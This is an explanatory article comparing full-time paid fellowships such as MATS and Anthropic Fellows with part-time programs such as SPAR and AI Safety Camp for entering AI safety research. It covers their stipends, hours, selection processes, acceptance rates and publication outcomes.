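# Full-time and part-time programs for entering AI safety research

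## The two formats and the programs that use them

AI safety researchers try to get advanced AI systems to do what people intend, and to limit the damage if they do not. Most technical work consists of experiments on language models, though some researchers work on mathematical theory and others on policy. Newcomers join training programs to learn how to do this research, produce a first paper they can show employers, and get to know people already in the field.

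A full-time fellowship takes about 35 to 40 hours a week or more, so participants can't also hold a full-time job. A part-time program commonly takes 5 to 20 hours a week and fits around a job or a degree. In both formats, participants spend a few months on a research project, usually under a mentor, a more experienced researcher who proposes or supervises the work. Organisers also call participants fellows, scholars, mentees or team members.

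### What comes along with the hours

Weekly hours define the two formats, but the formats also tend to differ in pay and location. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, sorts fellowships into "part-time, unpaid, online" and "full-time, paid, on-site" and advises most newcomers to try the part-time ones first.

The clearest difference between full-time and part-time programs is pay. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offered fellows in its May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week. MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London whose name once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, offers $6,400 a month for winter 2027 and also covers housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) gives each participant £15,000 for 13 weeks. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, offers £10,000 for ten weeks (Reuben,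 2026, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*). Among the part-time programs, SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) has been described by its organisers as a "volunteer" program. AI Safety Camp, the oldest part-time program, has raised money for stipends to low-income participants, but applicants can't count on them. After the 2024 camp, its organisers reported that the stipend fund was empty or very close to it.

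The two formats differ almost as sharply in location. Some full-time fellowships, including LASR Labs and the Pivotal Research Fellowship, are residential, meaning that participants must live or work near one another throughout. Pivotal fellows spend nine weeks in the same London co-working space that LASR uses (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). MATS fellows typically share an office, meals and housing. SPAR and AI Safety Camp run online, and AI Safety Camp considers it a strength that it hosts researchers outside the hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

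The full-time programs are also harder to enter. MATS admits roughly one applicant in twenty, while SPAR admits one in five. The written requirements differ less than those rates suggest. MATS does not ask for prior AI safety experience, and Anthropic tells applicants that they need no PhD, machine learning background or published papers. SPAR requires no research experience, and many of its mentees have none. The formats differ more in how strong the competition is. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that the median person admitted to a full-time, on-site fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or something equivalent. That estimate is anecdotal and covers only technical research, so it is a rough guide at best.

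These features probably occur together for economic reasons. Few people can give up 40 hours a week for three months without an income, so an unpaid full-time program would exclude anyone without savings. Stipends, desks and housing make each place expensive, which limits the number of places. With many applicants for those places, organisers can pick people with a track record. The part-time programs avoid most of those costs. Kairos, the nonprofit that now runs SPAR, chose it as one of several programs with a low marginal cost per participant and has grown it on that basis.

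The table lists the terms of nine programs for rounds that ran or took applications in 2026. Cohort sizes are the latest available, with dates given for older figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Program | Hours a week | Length | Place | Pay | Cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-time** | | | | | |
| MATS | 40 | 12 weeks (10 in autumn 2026) | Berkeley or London; remote by exception | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel | 120 (summer 2026) |
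| Anthropic Fellows | 40 | 4 months | Berkeley or London, or remote within the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | 32 (fall 2025) |
| LASR Labs | Full-time | 13 weeks | London | £15,000, plus food and flights | – (teams of 3–4) |
| Pivotal | Full-time | 9 weeks | London | £6,000–8,000, plus travel, weekday meals, housing aid | About 25 |
| ERA | Full-time | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK | £10,000, plus meals and travel | – |
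| **Part-time** | | | | | |
| SPAR | 5–20, more recently 5–40 | 3 months | Remote | None | Over 500 expected |
| AI Safety Camp | 10, plus a weekly meeting | 3 months | Online | None as a rule | 159 (2024) |
| MARS | Full-time first week, then part-time | About 10 weeks | One week on site, then remote | None | – |
| Apart Fellowship | Part-time | 4–6 months, after two earlier stages | Online | None | – |

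The formats differ in weekly hours, not necessarily in calendar length. A part-time SPAR project lasts about as long as a full-time LASR project and longer than a full-time Pivotal project did in summer 2026.

Pay varies widely among the full-time programs. Averaged over the length of the program, the British stipends come to about £670 a week for a junior Pivotal fellow, £1,000 at ERA, £1,150 at LASR and £2,310 for an Anthropic fellow in London. Free meals and housing make up some of the difference, but a person with rent to pay or children to support may be able to afford one of these fellowships and not another.

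The terms also change quickly. LASR Labs paid £11,000 for its 13-week summer 2026 round and now pays £15,000 for a round of the same length. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026. Pivotal's next round, which Tobias H announced on the forum LessWrong, starts on January 18 and runs for 15 weeks, up from nine. Anthropic's figure of 32 fellows is surely out of date, because Anthropic now counts more than 200 since early 2025. Any statistic about these programs' alumni therefore describes people who joined on older terms, often with less money or less time.

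The length column also leaves out extensions, which are a large part of what a full-time fellowship offers. MATS fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and about three quarters of them go on to do it. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the fellowship experience, weighted by the time fellows spend. Pivotal offers strong projects up to six more months, and ERA has a similar scheme for its top fellows. Many SPAR mentees also keep working with their mentors after the three months, but the standard arrangement doesn't include a funded full-time position.

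### Programs that blur the line

SPAR has moved furthest from its original hours. Its website gave the range as 5 to 20 hours a week before applications opened for the spring 2026 round, and SPAR repeated those figures when it announced the round's projects. On a version of the site with a January 18 application deadline, SPAR invites people to commit 5 to 40 hours but still presents the program as one that fits alongside other commitments. The change in actual hours may be smaller than the new range suggests. On an older page for mentees, SPAR already put the usual load at "4 to 20+" hours and said that an organiser would contact anyone whose accepted projects added up to more than 30 hours a week, to check that they could keep it up. Some mentees were therefore already close to full-time hours. A mentee who now spends 40 hours a week on a SPAR project works as much as a full-time fellow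 but does not get a stipend or an office.

Anthropic's fellowship is full-time but not strictly residential. When Anthropic announced the program in 2024, it was open to fellows with other obligations, such as coursework, but they still had to be able to spend 40 hours a week on research. In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic asks for full-time availability for four months, expects 40 hours a week, and no longer mentions coursework. Fellows may work remotely from anywhere in the US, the UK or Canada.

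MATS can reduce the commitment from 40 hours a week to 20, case by case, for "exceptionally strong candidates with significant concurrent responsibilities". It still expects these fellows at core activities and most events. A fellow who needs a J-1 visa to enter the United States cannot take part part-time there, and would have to work remotely or from Britain. Remote participation is a separate exception that depends mainly on whether the mentor is willing.

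MARS, a part-time mentorship program with roots in Cambridge, England, opens with a full-time week in person. In 2026, participants met in July and then worked remotely for another eight to ten weeks. The first week lets participants work in the same room as their team, which the other online programs don't offer, but people with jobs need to take about a week off.

The path to the Apart Fellowship starts with a three-day online hackathon, a compressed version of the research process. The organisers invite the better teams to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, and some of those teams go on to a fellowship of four to six months. Someone who planned only for a weekend can end up in a project longer than any that SPAR or AI Safety Camp runs by default. Admission also differs from a decision based on a written application, because the organisers have seen the participant's work twice by the time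 the fellowship begins.

### How the programs grew

AI Safety Camp, the earliest of these programs, held its first camp in person in 2018 and moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Running online let it take many participants with very few staff. Two organisers ran the ninth camp, in early 2024, for 159 participants, its most up to then. The eleventh camp ran from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects.

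MATS started in late 2021 and has supported more than 500 researchers. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned, a ratio that would be hard to reach on a low budget. In autumn 2026 it went from two cohorts a year to three. Anthropic's program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in April 2026.

Organisers from student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started SPAR. They matched students around the world with advisors and ran two waves of applications because the universities kept different calendars. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, took over the program that year. SPAR has since grown fivefold, and in its most recent round Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees, several times as many as MATS has ever taken at once. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects.

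That growth may change the format. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programs. It plans to stop limiting SPAR's variable costs, such as computing, and to hire research managers who will help newer mentors and follow up with mentees. MATS already has research managers, who meet most of its fellows every week. If Kairos carries out this plan, SPAR mentees in 2027 will still work part-time from home, but with some of the support that until now mostly full-time programs have provided.

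### Comparing programs and comparing schedules

Suppose that a year after their programs ended, more MATS fellows than SPAR mentees held jobs in AI safety. The fellows' longer working week might be the reason, but so might other differences between the programs. The fellows drew a stipend, so they could put the project ahead of paid work. They shared an office with people who knew of openings, and most of them could go on to a funded extension. MATS had also chosen them from a far more competitive pool, so many might have found such jobs without the program, which would be a selection effect. Because a bare comparison of the two programs does not separate these explanations, a prospective participant cannot use it to work out what 30 more hours a week would do for them.

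A better comparison would vary only the hours within a single program. Hours do vary within both SPAR and MATS, but so do the kinds of people who work them. MATS grants its 20-hour weeks to candidates it considers exceptionally strong, so good results from half-time fellows would be weak evidence about half-time work. SPAR mentees choose their own hours within what a project needs. Someone with 40 free hours a week may be between jobs, on a summer break or living on savings, and probably differs from someone who fits in five hours after work in ways that also affect whether they can take a research job when one comes up.

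## Who applies and who is admitted

A person's job, studies, family and passport determine whether they can apply to a program. Organisers then choose among the applicants. Published acceptance rates count only those applicants, so a program can have a high acceptance rate even if many people who would have liked to join could not apply.

### Who is free to apply

To join a full-time fellowship, most employees would have to resign or negotiate a long leave. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applications for winter 2027 closed on September 6, offers go out in early to mid-November and the program starts on January 19. Admitted fellows therefore have about two months to give notice, sublet a flat and sort out a visa, without knowing whether an extension or a job will follow.

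Students can join a full-time program more easily in summer. MATS has scheduled its next summer cohort for June 1 to August 20, 2027, during many universities' long vacation, whereas its winter cohort runs through the middle of term. SPAR's spring 2026 round also ran during term, but students could fit its shorter hours around their courses. SPAR invited everyone from undergraduates to working professionals. People with permanent jobs don't get a long summer vacation, so a part-time program may be the only kind they can join without quitting.

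MATS makes limited exceptions for people with family obligations. It describes remote participation and a 20-hour week as options for exceptional candidates, and the shorter week cuts the stipend from $1,600 a week to $800. A parent who can work only half-time therefore has to be a stronger candidate than other fellows.

Citizenship also affects who can take part. MATS provides J-1 visas for fellows who come to the United States but offers no visa support for London, and Anthropic's remote option covers only three countries. SPAR mentees work from wherever they live.

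Experienced professionals often face several of these constraints at once. Among 18 people interviewed while trying to move into AI safety from other careers, at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others kept their jobs and spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and mentoring programs. One built evaluation tools without pay at night and on weekends. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years of experience, described the move as their most complicated career change, and seven had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article about the field's talent pipelines, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Much of what they described also concerned job applications, not fellowships.

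### How organisers choose

MATS (2026) has published an unusually detailed review of how it chose its summer 2026 fellows. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. In the empirical track, by far the largest, a language model then scored the remaining applications, weighting research skills at 50%, technical ability at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Applicants who scored high enough could apply to individual mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted.

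This scoring gives an advantage to people who already do similar research. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it came from an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it came from a distant one. If all the scores use the same scale, an applicant with top marks throughout would lose a fifth of their total because their research was in a distant field. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook, and it has taken fellows from physics, mathematics and security studies. Such applicants can get in, but they have to make up for the deduction elsewhere in the application.

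References work in a similar way. According to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, mentors were 12.4% more likely to rank applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation than applicants without one. This was the largest increase for any type of reference, and applicants with references from government, policy or other industries were less likely to be ranked. The reference itself may not be the cause, since people who have worked at an AI safety organisation also tend to have more relevant experience. Still, a civil servant with 20 years' experience will probably find that their best referees don't help much. Three of the organisations in the interviews with career changers said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field.

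Good applications don't reliably predict good work in the program. Across three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted whom MATS admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom had done well on the test. But application data as a whole explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS has probably turned away a fair number of people who would have done as well as those it admitted.

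Many of those people try again. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of the difference to the early stages, but among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, they still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. Practice may help, or the people who reapply may mostly be those who came close last time.

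Applying also takes time, which is a burden for people who have little to spare. MATS advises setting aside a few hours for the first stage. Applicants for empirical research who advance may then have to take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment before any interviews or work tests with mentors.

SPAR's mentors choose whom to admit, and applicants get a separate decision on each project they apply to. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often want something specific, such as economics or experience with fine-tuning, and may turn down a brilliant applicant who lacks it. Competition varies widely between projects, which drew from five to 249 applications each in fall 2025.

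The number of applications a person sends therefore makes a large difference. In that round, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Each extra application seems to have helped a little less. If each of a person's applications had an equal and independent chance, the success rate per application would be roughly 9% for people who sent one or two and 5% for people who sent six to ten. Sending more is still sensible, though the people who did so may also have been keener or better prepared.

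### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who entered the first stage as an applicant. Of those who completed every stage, about 7% were accepted.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 804 reached the mentors. Mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS made 126 offers (5.7% of applicants). MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted, or 4.9% of all applicants. The number who reached the mentors is less certain than the other figures, because B2 puts it at 1,059. It is hard to say whether MATS has become more selective since summer 2025, because the 2026 offer rate falls between the two 2025 figures and MATS reorganised the stages between the two summers.

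Anthropic's fellowship was even more selective, with 32 places for 2,000 applicants worldwide in its second cohort, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship*. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the number of applications above 2,000, which makes the acceptance rate at most 1.6%. Anthropic has since taken many more fellows, so the current rate could be quite different.

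SPAR's figure of one in five is out of date. It comes from fall 2025 and applies to people who chose three to five projects. Kairos has since reported 6,000 applications for a single round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, with well over 500 places expected. That implies an acceptance rate a little above 8%.

The calculation depends on whether "applications" means people or project applications, since one person can apply to many projects. It very probably means people. *Head of SPAR*, a Kairos job advertisement from June 2026, describes a typical round as having more than 2,000 applicants and more than 400 mentees, which fits well with 2,400 people. If the 2,400 were instead project applications and each person sent three, only about 800 people would have applied and SPAR would have admitted half of them, far above even the 33% admission rate of its most prolific applicants in fall 2025.

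| Program and round | Applicants | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% of all applicants; about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers, 108 accepted | 5.7% by offers; 4.9% by acceptances |
| Anthropic Fellows, fall 2025 | Over 2,000 | 32 | At most 1.6% |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | – | 309 | 13%, 20% or 33%, by number of projects applied to |
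| SPAR, spring 2026 | 2,400 | Over 400 | About 17% |
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | 6,000 | Well over 500 expected | 8% or more |

SPAR's latest acceptance rate may turn out higher than its forecast implies. SPAR expected just over 200 mentees in fall 2025 and took 309. If it exceeds its forecast by the same proportion again, the rate will be about 13%. Kairos says that the number of strong applications has grown but that many of the new ones are of lower quality, so a well-prepared applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than the overall rate has.

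Even so, SPAR is probably closer to twice as easy to enter as MATS than four times as easy. Other part-time programs may be as selective as the full-time ones. The *Roadmap* rates all four of the other part-time fellowships on the list as more selective than SPAR, and gives figures for one of them, the Apart Fellowship. Between 5% and 20% of hackathon submissions lead to a place in Apart's Studio, and 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship. This means 2% to 8% of submissions lead to the fellowship, about the same range as MATS.

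### Where participants come from

On its profile page, Kairos reports that SPAR had 309 mentees from 55 countries in fall 2025. MATS describes roughly half of its fellows as "international". The two figures can't be compared because one is a count of countries and the other is a share of fellows.

There is demand outside the usual hubs. The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month program in Cape Town, accepted 10 fellows, about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

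The education figures cover MATS applicants, not the people MATS admitted. In the winter 2026 round, 28% of applicants were educated to doctoral level, 36% to master's level and 35% to bachelor's level, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The doctoral share was up from 20% three rounds earlier. MATS concludes that its applicants are slowly becoming less formally credentialed, but its figures through winter 2026 contradict this. The summer 2026 percentages add up to only 75%, so they can't show whether that conclusion is right.

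SPAR accepts undergraduates, doctoral candidates and professionals, but no comparable breakdown of how many it admits from each group seems to exist. Its mentees may well be younger and less experienced on average than MATS fellows, given the differences in entry requirements and competition, but the public figures are not enough to establish this.

MATS has better data on gender. According to MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 430 of the 1,373 summer 2026 applicants with a recorded gender (31%) were women, up from 24% three rounds earlier. About 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men met the mentors' standard, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If women remain a minority among fellows, it is probably mainly because fewer women than men apply.

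### Do part-time programs widen access?

Part-time programs let people try research without quitting a job or moving to another country, which helps an engineer with a mortgage or a student in a country with no AI safety organisations. But most of these programs don't pay, so participants need another source of income and enough free time for the research.

Ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours of unpaid work, and 20 hours a week is about 260. Someone with a 40-hour job who takes on a 20-hour SPAR project works 60 hours a week until it ends. A person without children might manage that for three months, but a single parent or someone who already needs a second job to pay the rent probably couldn't.

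For a person with no savings and no job to protect, a full-time fellowship can be more accessible than a part-time program. A recent graduate could live on the MATS stipend, especially with free housing. But MATS is hard to get into, and people with little research experience have a better chance at SPAR, where they would have to support themselves. Three of the professionals interviewed said they could afford an unpaid transition but knew others who could not.

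Stipends would ease part of this problem. In June 2026, Kairos listed payments to mentees among the changes it was considering for SPAR. With a stipend, a mentee on hourly wages could give up some shifts for research. A salaried parent whose evenings are already full would gain much less.

We don't know how many people each format excludes, because programs collect data only from those who apply. None of the published breakdowns covers applicants' employment, caring responsibilities, disabilities or household income. Eighteen of the 126 people with MATS offers in summer 2026 did not take them up, and MATS doesn't report whether they had found something better or were unable to attend. For SPAR, the most useful missing figure is the number of mentees who could have joined a full-time program if admitted. If most are students with free summers, the part-time format has opened the field to fewer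 new people than the size of its cohorts suggests.

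## Working hours and the depth of a project

Over 12 weeks, one person working 10 hours a week puts 120 hours into a project, and one person working 40 hours a week puts in 480. Four people working 10 hours a week each also put in 480 hours in total. Part-time programs mostly depend on teams to reach totals of that size.

The average SPAR project is close to the four-person example. Kairos counted 80 SPAR projects and 309 mentees in fall 2025, or nearly four mentees per project. If each mentee worked 10 hours a week, the average project got about 39 hours a week, nearly the same as one full-time person. Projects vary widely, though, and on an older page for mentors SPAR gave a range of 5 to 100 hours a week for the whole team, or 60 to 1,200 hours over 12 weeks. A project at the top of that range gets two and a half times as many hours as one MATS fellow working alone.

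### Four people at 10 hours, one person at 40

Four part-time researchers will probably get less done in a combined 480 hours than one full-time researcher of the same ability would in 480 hours. Much of the difference comes from work that each person has to do separately. If it takes each person 20 hours to read the background papers and learn the code, the full-time researcher spends 20 hours on this and the team spends 80.

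Meetings also take more time from a team than from a fellow working alone. If a team of four meets its mentor for an hour each week and meets without the mentor for another hour, its members together spend 8 of their 40 weekly hours in meetings. The fellow needs only the hour with the mentor. Over 12 weeks, the team spends 96 hours in meetings and the fellow spends 12.

People also forget things between sessions. Someone who does all their research on Saturdays comes back to code they last saw a week earlier and has to work out why they dropped one dataset or stopped trusting a result. If this takes each person an hour a week, the team loses another 48 hours. On these assumptions, the team has 256 hours left for research and the fellow has 448. The assumptions are only illustrative, and a well-organised team could do better, but it would have to do much better to match the fellow's research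 time.

When one team member runs an experiment and another analyses it, the first has to explain what they did, and a misunderstanding may go unnoticed until the next weekly meeting. The team may also have nobody who understands the whole problem. The person who wrote the evaluation code might know that it handles long answers badly, while the person interpreting the results sees only that the model does worse on them. A researcher who had done both jobs would connect the two much sooner.

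Working in a team partly makes up for this. A paper can require engineering, theory, experimental design and academic writing, and few beginners are good at all of them. A team with the right mix of skills may finish a project that no member could finish alone, however many hours they had. Teammates also notice when someone is about to spend weeks on an idea that won't work.

How much a team loses depends on how easily the work divides. AI Safety Camp (2023) describes one of its teams, a group of 12 that studied new ways of working with language models. The team split its work into six smaller projects, including a simulated discussion forum and a plugin that prompted writers with questions, and most of these could proceed independently. Four people trying to prove one theorem would find it much harder to divide the work.

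### What a longer calendar helps with

Some parts of research take days or weeks no matter how many hours a person has free. A model may need two days to train, and a colleague may take a week to comment on a draft. Part-time participants lose little by waiting, because they would have been at their jobs anyway, while full-time fellows have to find something else useful to do.

When mentor meetings are weekly, spreading the work over more weeks also gives a researcher more feedback per hour worked. A full-time fellow can spend 40 hours on a mistake before anyone else sees it, compared with 10 hours for a participant who works 10 hours a week. Over 48 weeks, that participant would work the same 480 hours as a fellow in a 12-week full-time program but have four times as many meetings.

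Part-time programs rarely offer this advantage in full, because most last about as long as full-time ones. Part-time participants get more weeks only if they keep working after the program ends.

A short, fixed length also affects which projects people choose. An open-ended conceptual question might take weeks of failed attempts before any progress is visible, so a team with a deadline has reason to prefer a project closer to engineering, where it can be fairly sure of getting a result. In interviews, participants in an earlier round of AI Safety Camp acknowledged that the camp was short and that they could have been more ambitious. They wanted to finish something they were proud of, and often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI.

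### How much work goes into a conference paper

Many newcomers hope to publish a paper at a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field. Most papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 had four or more authors. By a rough estimate, a typical four-author paper takes three people working 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months, plus a senior scientist working 2 to 5 hours a week. The estimate puts the total at about six months of full-time work by one person.

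The sum is about right. Four months is 17.3 weeks, so the three main authors would work 780 to 1,040 hours between them and the senior author 35 to 87, for a total of roughly 810 to 1,130 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need 4.7 to 6.5 months, with a midpoint of 5.6. The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic because they are one person's judgement rather than recorded hours, and they leave out abandoned projects.

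The table compares the estimate with the time available in several kinds of project. It assumes a 40-hour week for full-time participants and leaves out mentors' hours, except in the last row.

| Project | People | Hours a week each | Weeks | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part-time participant | 1 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| One full-time fellow | 1 | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Part-time team of four | 4 | 10 | 12 | 480 |
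| Average SPAR project, fall 2025 | 3.9 | 5–20 | 13 | 250–1,000 |
| LASR Labs team | 3–4 | 40 | 13 | 1,560–2,080 |
| Typical conference paper (estimate) | 4 | 15–20 for three authors, 2–5 for the fourth | 17.3 | 810–1,130 |

One full-time fellow or a part-time team of four has about half the hours that a conference paper takes. Only the full-time team at LASR Labs has comfortably more than enough. At AI Safety Camp, each participant has traditionally worked about 100 hours, roughly a tenth of what a paper takes, so a team of five would have about half the hours, before subtracting time spent on coordination.

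A person working alone for 10 hours a week would need 81 to 113 weeks, or about a year and a half to two years. By then another group might well have published the same result. For a beginner with a job, joining a team is probably the only realistic way to publish a first conference paper within a year.

MATS has seen the same shortage of time among its full-time fellows. In spring 2024, 36 of them continued from the ten-week program into a four-month extension. Almost all told MATS that they had only started to build momentum by then and were far from having publishable results. At 40 hours a week, they would have worked about 400 hours in the program and 660 in the extension, which ran from April 1 to July 25. The total of 1,060 is close to the top of the range for a conference paper. Even then, output fell short of initial goals for a third of the fellows who gave feedback, met them for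 a third and exceeded them for a third.

### What counts as a publication

Organisers use "publication" for several different things. Anyone can post on LessWrong, and authors can put a preprint online without peer review. Conference workshops review papers but often accept short or preliminary ones. The main conferences reject most submissions and usually expect a more complete set of experiments. A program could therefore have a high publication rate even if few of its participants have finished a full paper.

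MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023, and 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. That figure combines different types of publication, and the most common was a LessWrong post (45%).

In the spring 2024 extension, about 75% of fellows published their research in some form, including posts and code. MATS gives two different accounts of how many had a peer-reviewed paper. In one, 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. In the other, 57% of all fellows had a peer-reviewed paper. In either case, many fellows who had worked full-time for six months had no peer-reviewed paper when MATS followed up about five months later.

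MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has newer figures from a tracker of alumni papers. The tracker lists each fellow under the last round they took part in, so fellows who did an extension appear separately from those who did only the main program.

| Main program | Published at least one paper, main program only | Published at least one paper, with extension |
|---|---|---|
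| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

The winter 2026 fellows had only had about six months to publish, so their rate will almost certainly rise. Excluding them, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had at least one paper. The older survey's figure was nearly the same (68%) but included forum posts, so the newer record is probably better.

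In all four earlier rounds, fellows who did an extension were more likely to have published than those who did only the main program (75% compared with 59% across the four rounds). The extra months of full-time work probably explain some of the difference, but the fellows who got extensions would probably have published more often even without them. In 2024 MATS accepted 72% of extension applicants, based partly on mentors' endorsements and the quality of their research plans, and fellows whose projects were going badly had less reason to apply.

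The difference in citations seems smaller. Fellows from winter 2023–24 who had an extension averaged 46 citations, and those without one averaged 42. For summer 2024, the averages were 38 and 33. A few widely cited papers can shift these averages a lot, so they are weak evidence either way. Still, an extension seems more clearly linked to whether fellows published than to how often their work was cited.

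MATS's 2025 alumni survey is the best source on the more demanding kind of publication, papers at top conferences. Adding up the rounds that MATS reports, about 68 of 106 respondents (64%) had published something since the program, and about 35 (33%) had a paper at a top conference. Without the summer 2025 fellows, who had had little time to publish, the shares rise to 77% and 40%. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, and some may have counted workshop papers at top conferences, so the true share with a main-conference paper is probably lower. Most fellows publish something, but even in a selective full-time program, most do not produce a main-conference paper.

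### What part-time projects produce

According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. SPAR does not give the share of projects that led to a paper, but other figures allow a rough check of this claim. SPAR research has appeared at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

Kairos reports that SPAR has supported more than 800 people and led to more than 50 publications. At fall 2025's average of 3.9 mentees per project, 800 people would have filled about 207 projects, so 50 publications would be about one for every four projects. If none of the fall 2025 projects had led to a publication yet, all 50 would have come from the 127 or so earlier projects, a rate of about 39%.

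Neither figure amounts to most projects. The claim could still be true, since "more than 50" is a minimum and Kairos may not have counted preprints or heard about every paper. Many projects are also very recent, as SPAR offered 46 in spring 2025 and almost three times as many a year later. But for now, a prospective mentee should not assume that the average project ends in a paper.

AI Safety Camp's project summaries show more clearly what teams have produced by the end of a part-time program. Of the fourteen teams formed in 2023, one had a draft paper when the camp ended, another planned to release a formal write-up, and a third expected to need a few more months to finish a report on how human values arise in the brain. Others had written forum posts. AI Safety Camp said most teams were continuing their work.

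Some of those teams weren't trying to write a paper. One drafted text for the safety standards that would support the European Union's AI Act, and its leader sat on the committee writing them. Another wrote two stories about AI systems getting out of control and turned one into a video. Projects from the tenth camp led to published papers, community resources and grants for further research, according to AI Safety Camp (2025). Counting papers would miss much of this work, and the draft standards could matter more than most workshop papers if the committee adopted them.

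EleutherAI, an open AI research group, ran a free online program in August 2025 that has better records than most. The program was not specifically about AI safety. It began with 12 projects, and at least four led to papers at conference workshops, with a few more under submission. Participants often kept working for several months after the program to get that far, and most of them had never published before. The four papers covered piano music, audio compression, vision-language models and a way to reduce false statements by language models, so only the last has much to do with safety.

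Publication rates per project can also differ greatly from rates per person. A third of EleutherAI's projects produced its four papers. Those papers have 27 author places in total, some of which may belong to mentors. The program admitted 142 people, so at most 19% of participants became authors on these papers. MATS's 69% is the share of fellows who have published, so it is more comparable to the 19% than to the one-third. However, MATS fellows had far more time and faced much stiffer competition to get in.

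Team papers also complicate the comparison. If four part-time participants write one paper together, all four count as published, just like a fellow who did most of the work on a paper alone. Publication rates per person can therefore overstate how much team programs produce per hour worked.

The work participants can do after a program officially ends seems to matter a great deal in both formats. Fellows with an extension get far more hours, but those without one soon need another source of income. A part-time participant with a job can continue working 10 hours a week as long as the team stays interested, and a team that stays together for a year could still finish a substantial paper.

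### Disagreement about the quality of the research

A leader of MATS has said he would bet that SPAR participants have significantly lower research impact on average than MATS fellows, though he added that there might be plenty of confounders. He made the comparison during an online argument about whether MATS was selecting the right people. His critic accepted the point but said it didn't answer the complaint about MATS.

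He is probably right about the averages, but he could win his bet even if part-time research were just as productive per hour. A mentee who works 10 hours a week puts in only a quarter of a full-time fellow's hours, and selection and stipends also favour the fellows.

Averages also don't account for the number of participants. In the round he was discussing, SPAR had roughly three times as many participants as MATS. If the average SPAR participant had a third of the impact of the average MATS participant, the two programs would have had about the same total impact, and SPAR would have done it without paying stipends. Nobody knows whether the real ratio is higher or lower than a third.

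The MATS leader suggested a long-term study comparing the alumni of several training programs. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programs, including MATS and SPAR, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. MATS replied that it was working on an updated impact analysis. An analysis of MATS alone would not settle the bet, because that would require measuring research quality the same way for MATS and SPAR and accounting for the difference in hours.

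Full-time projects have drawn criticism too. In the same discussion, a researcher who mentors at MATS said he had looked around a display of fellows' posters, and a large majority of the projects seemed to be fairly "shallow" investigations. He acknowledged that nobody could easily complete deep scientific work in three months, but complained that few of the projects seemed even to be heading in that direction. He said this was an impression from a quick look, though he knows the program well.

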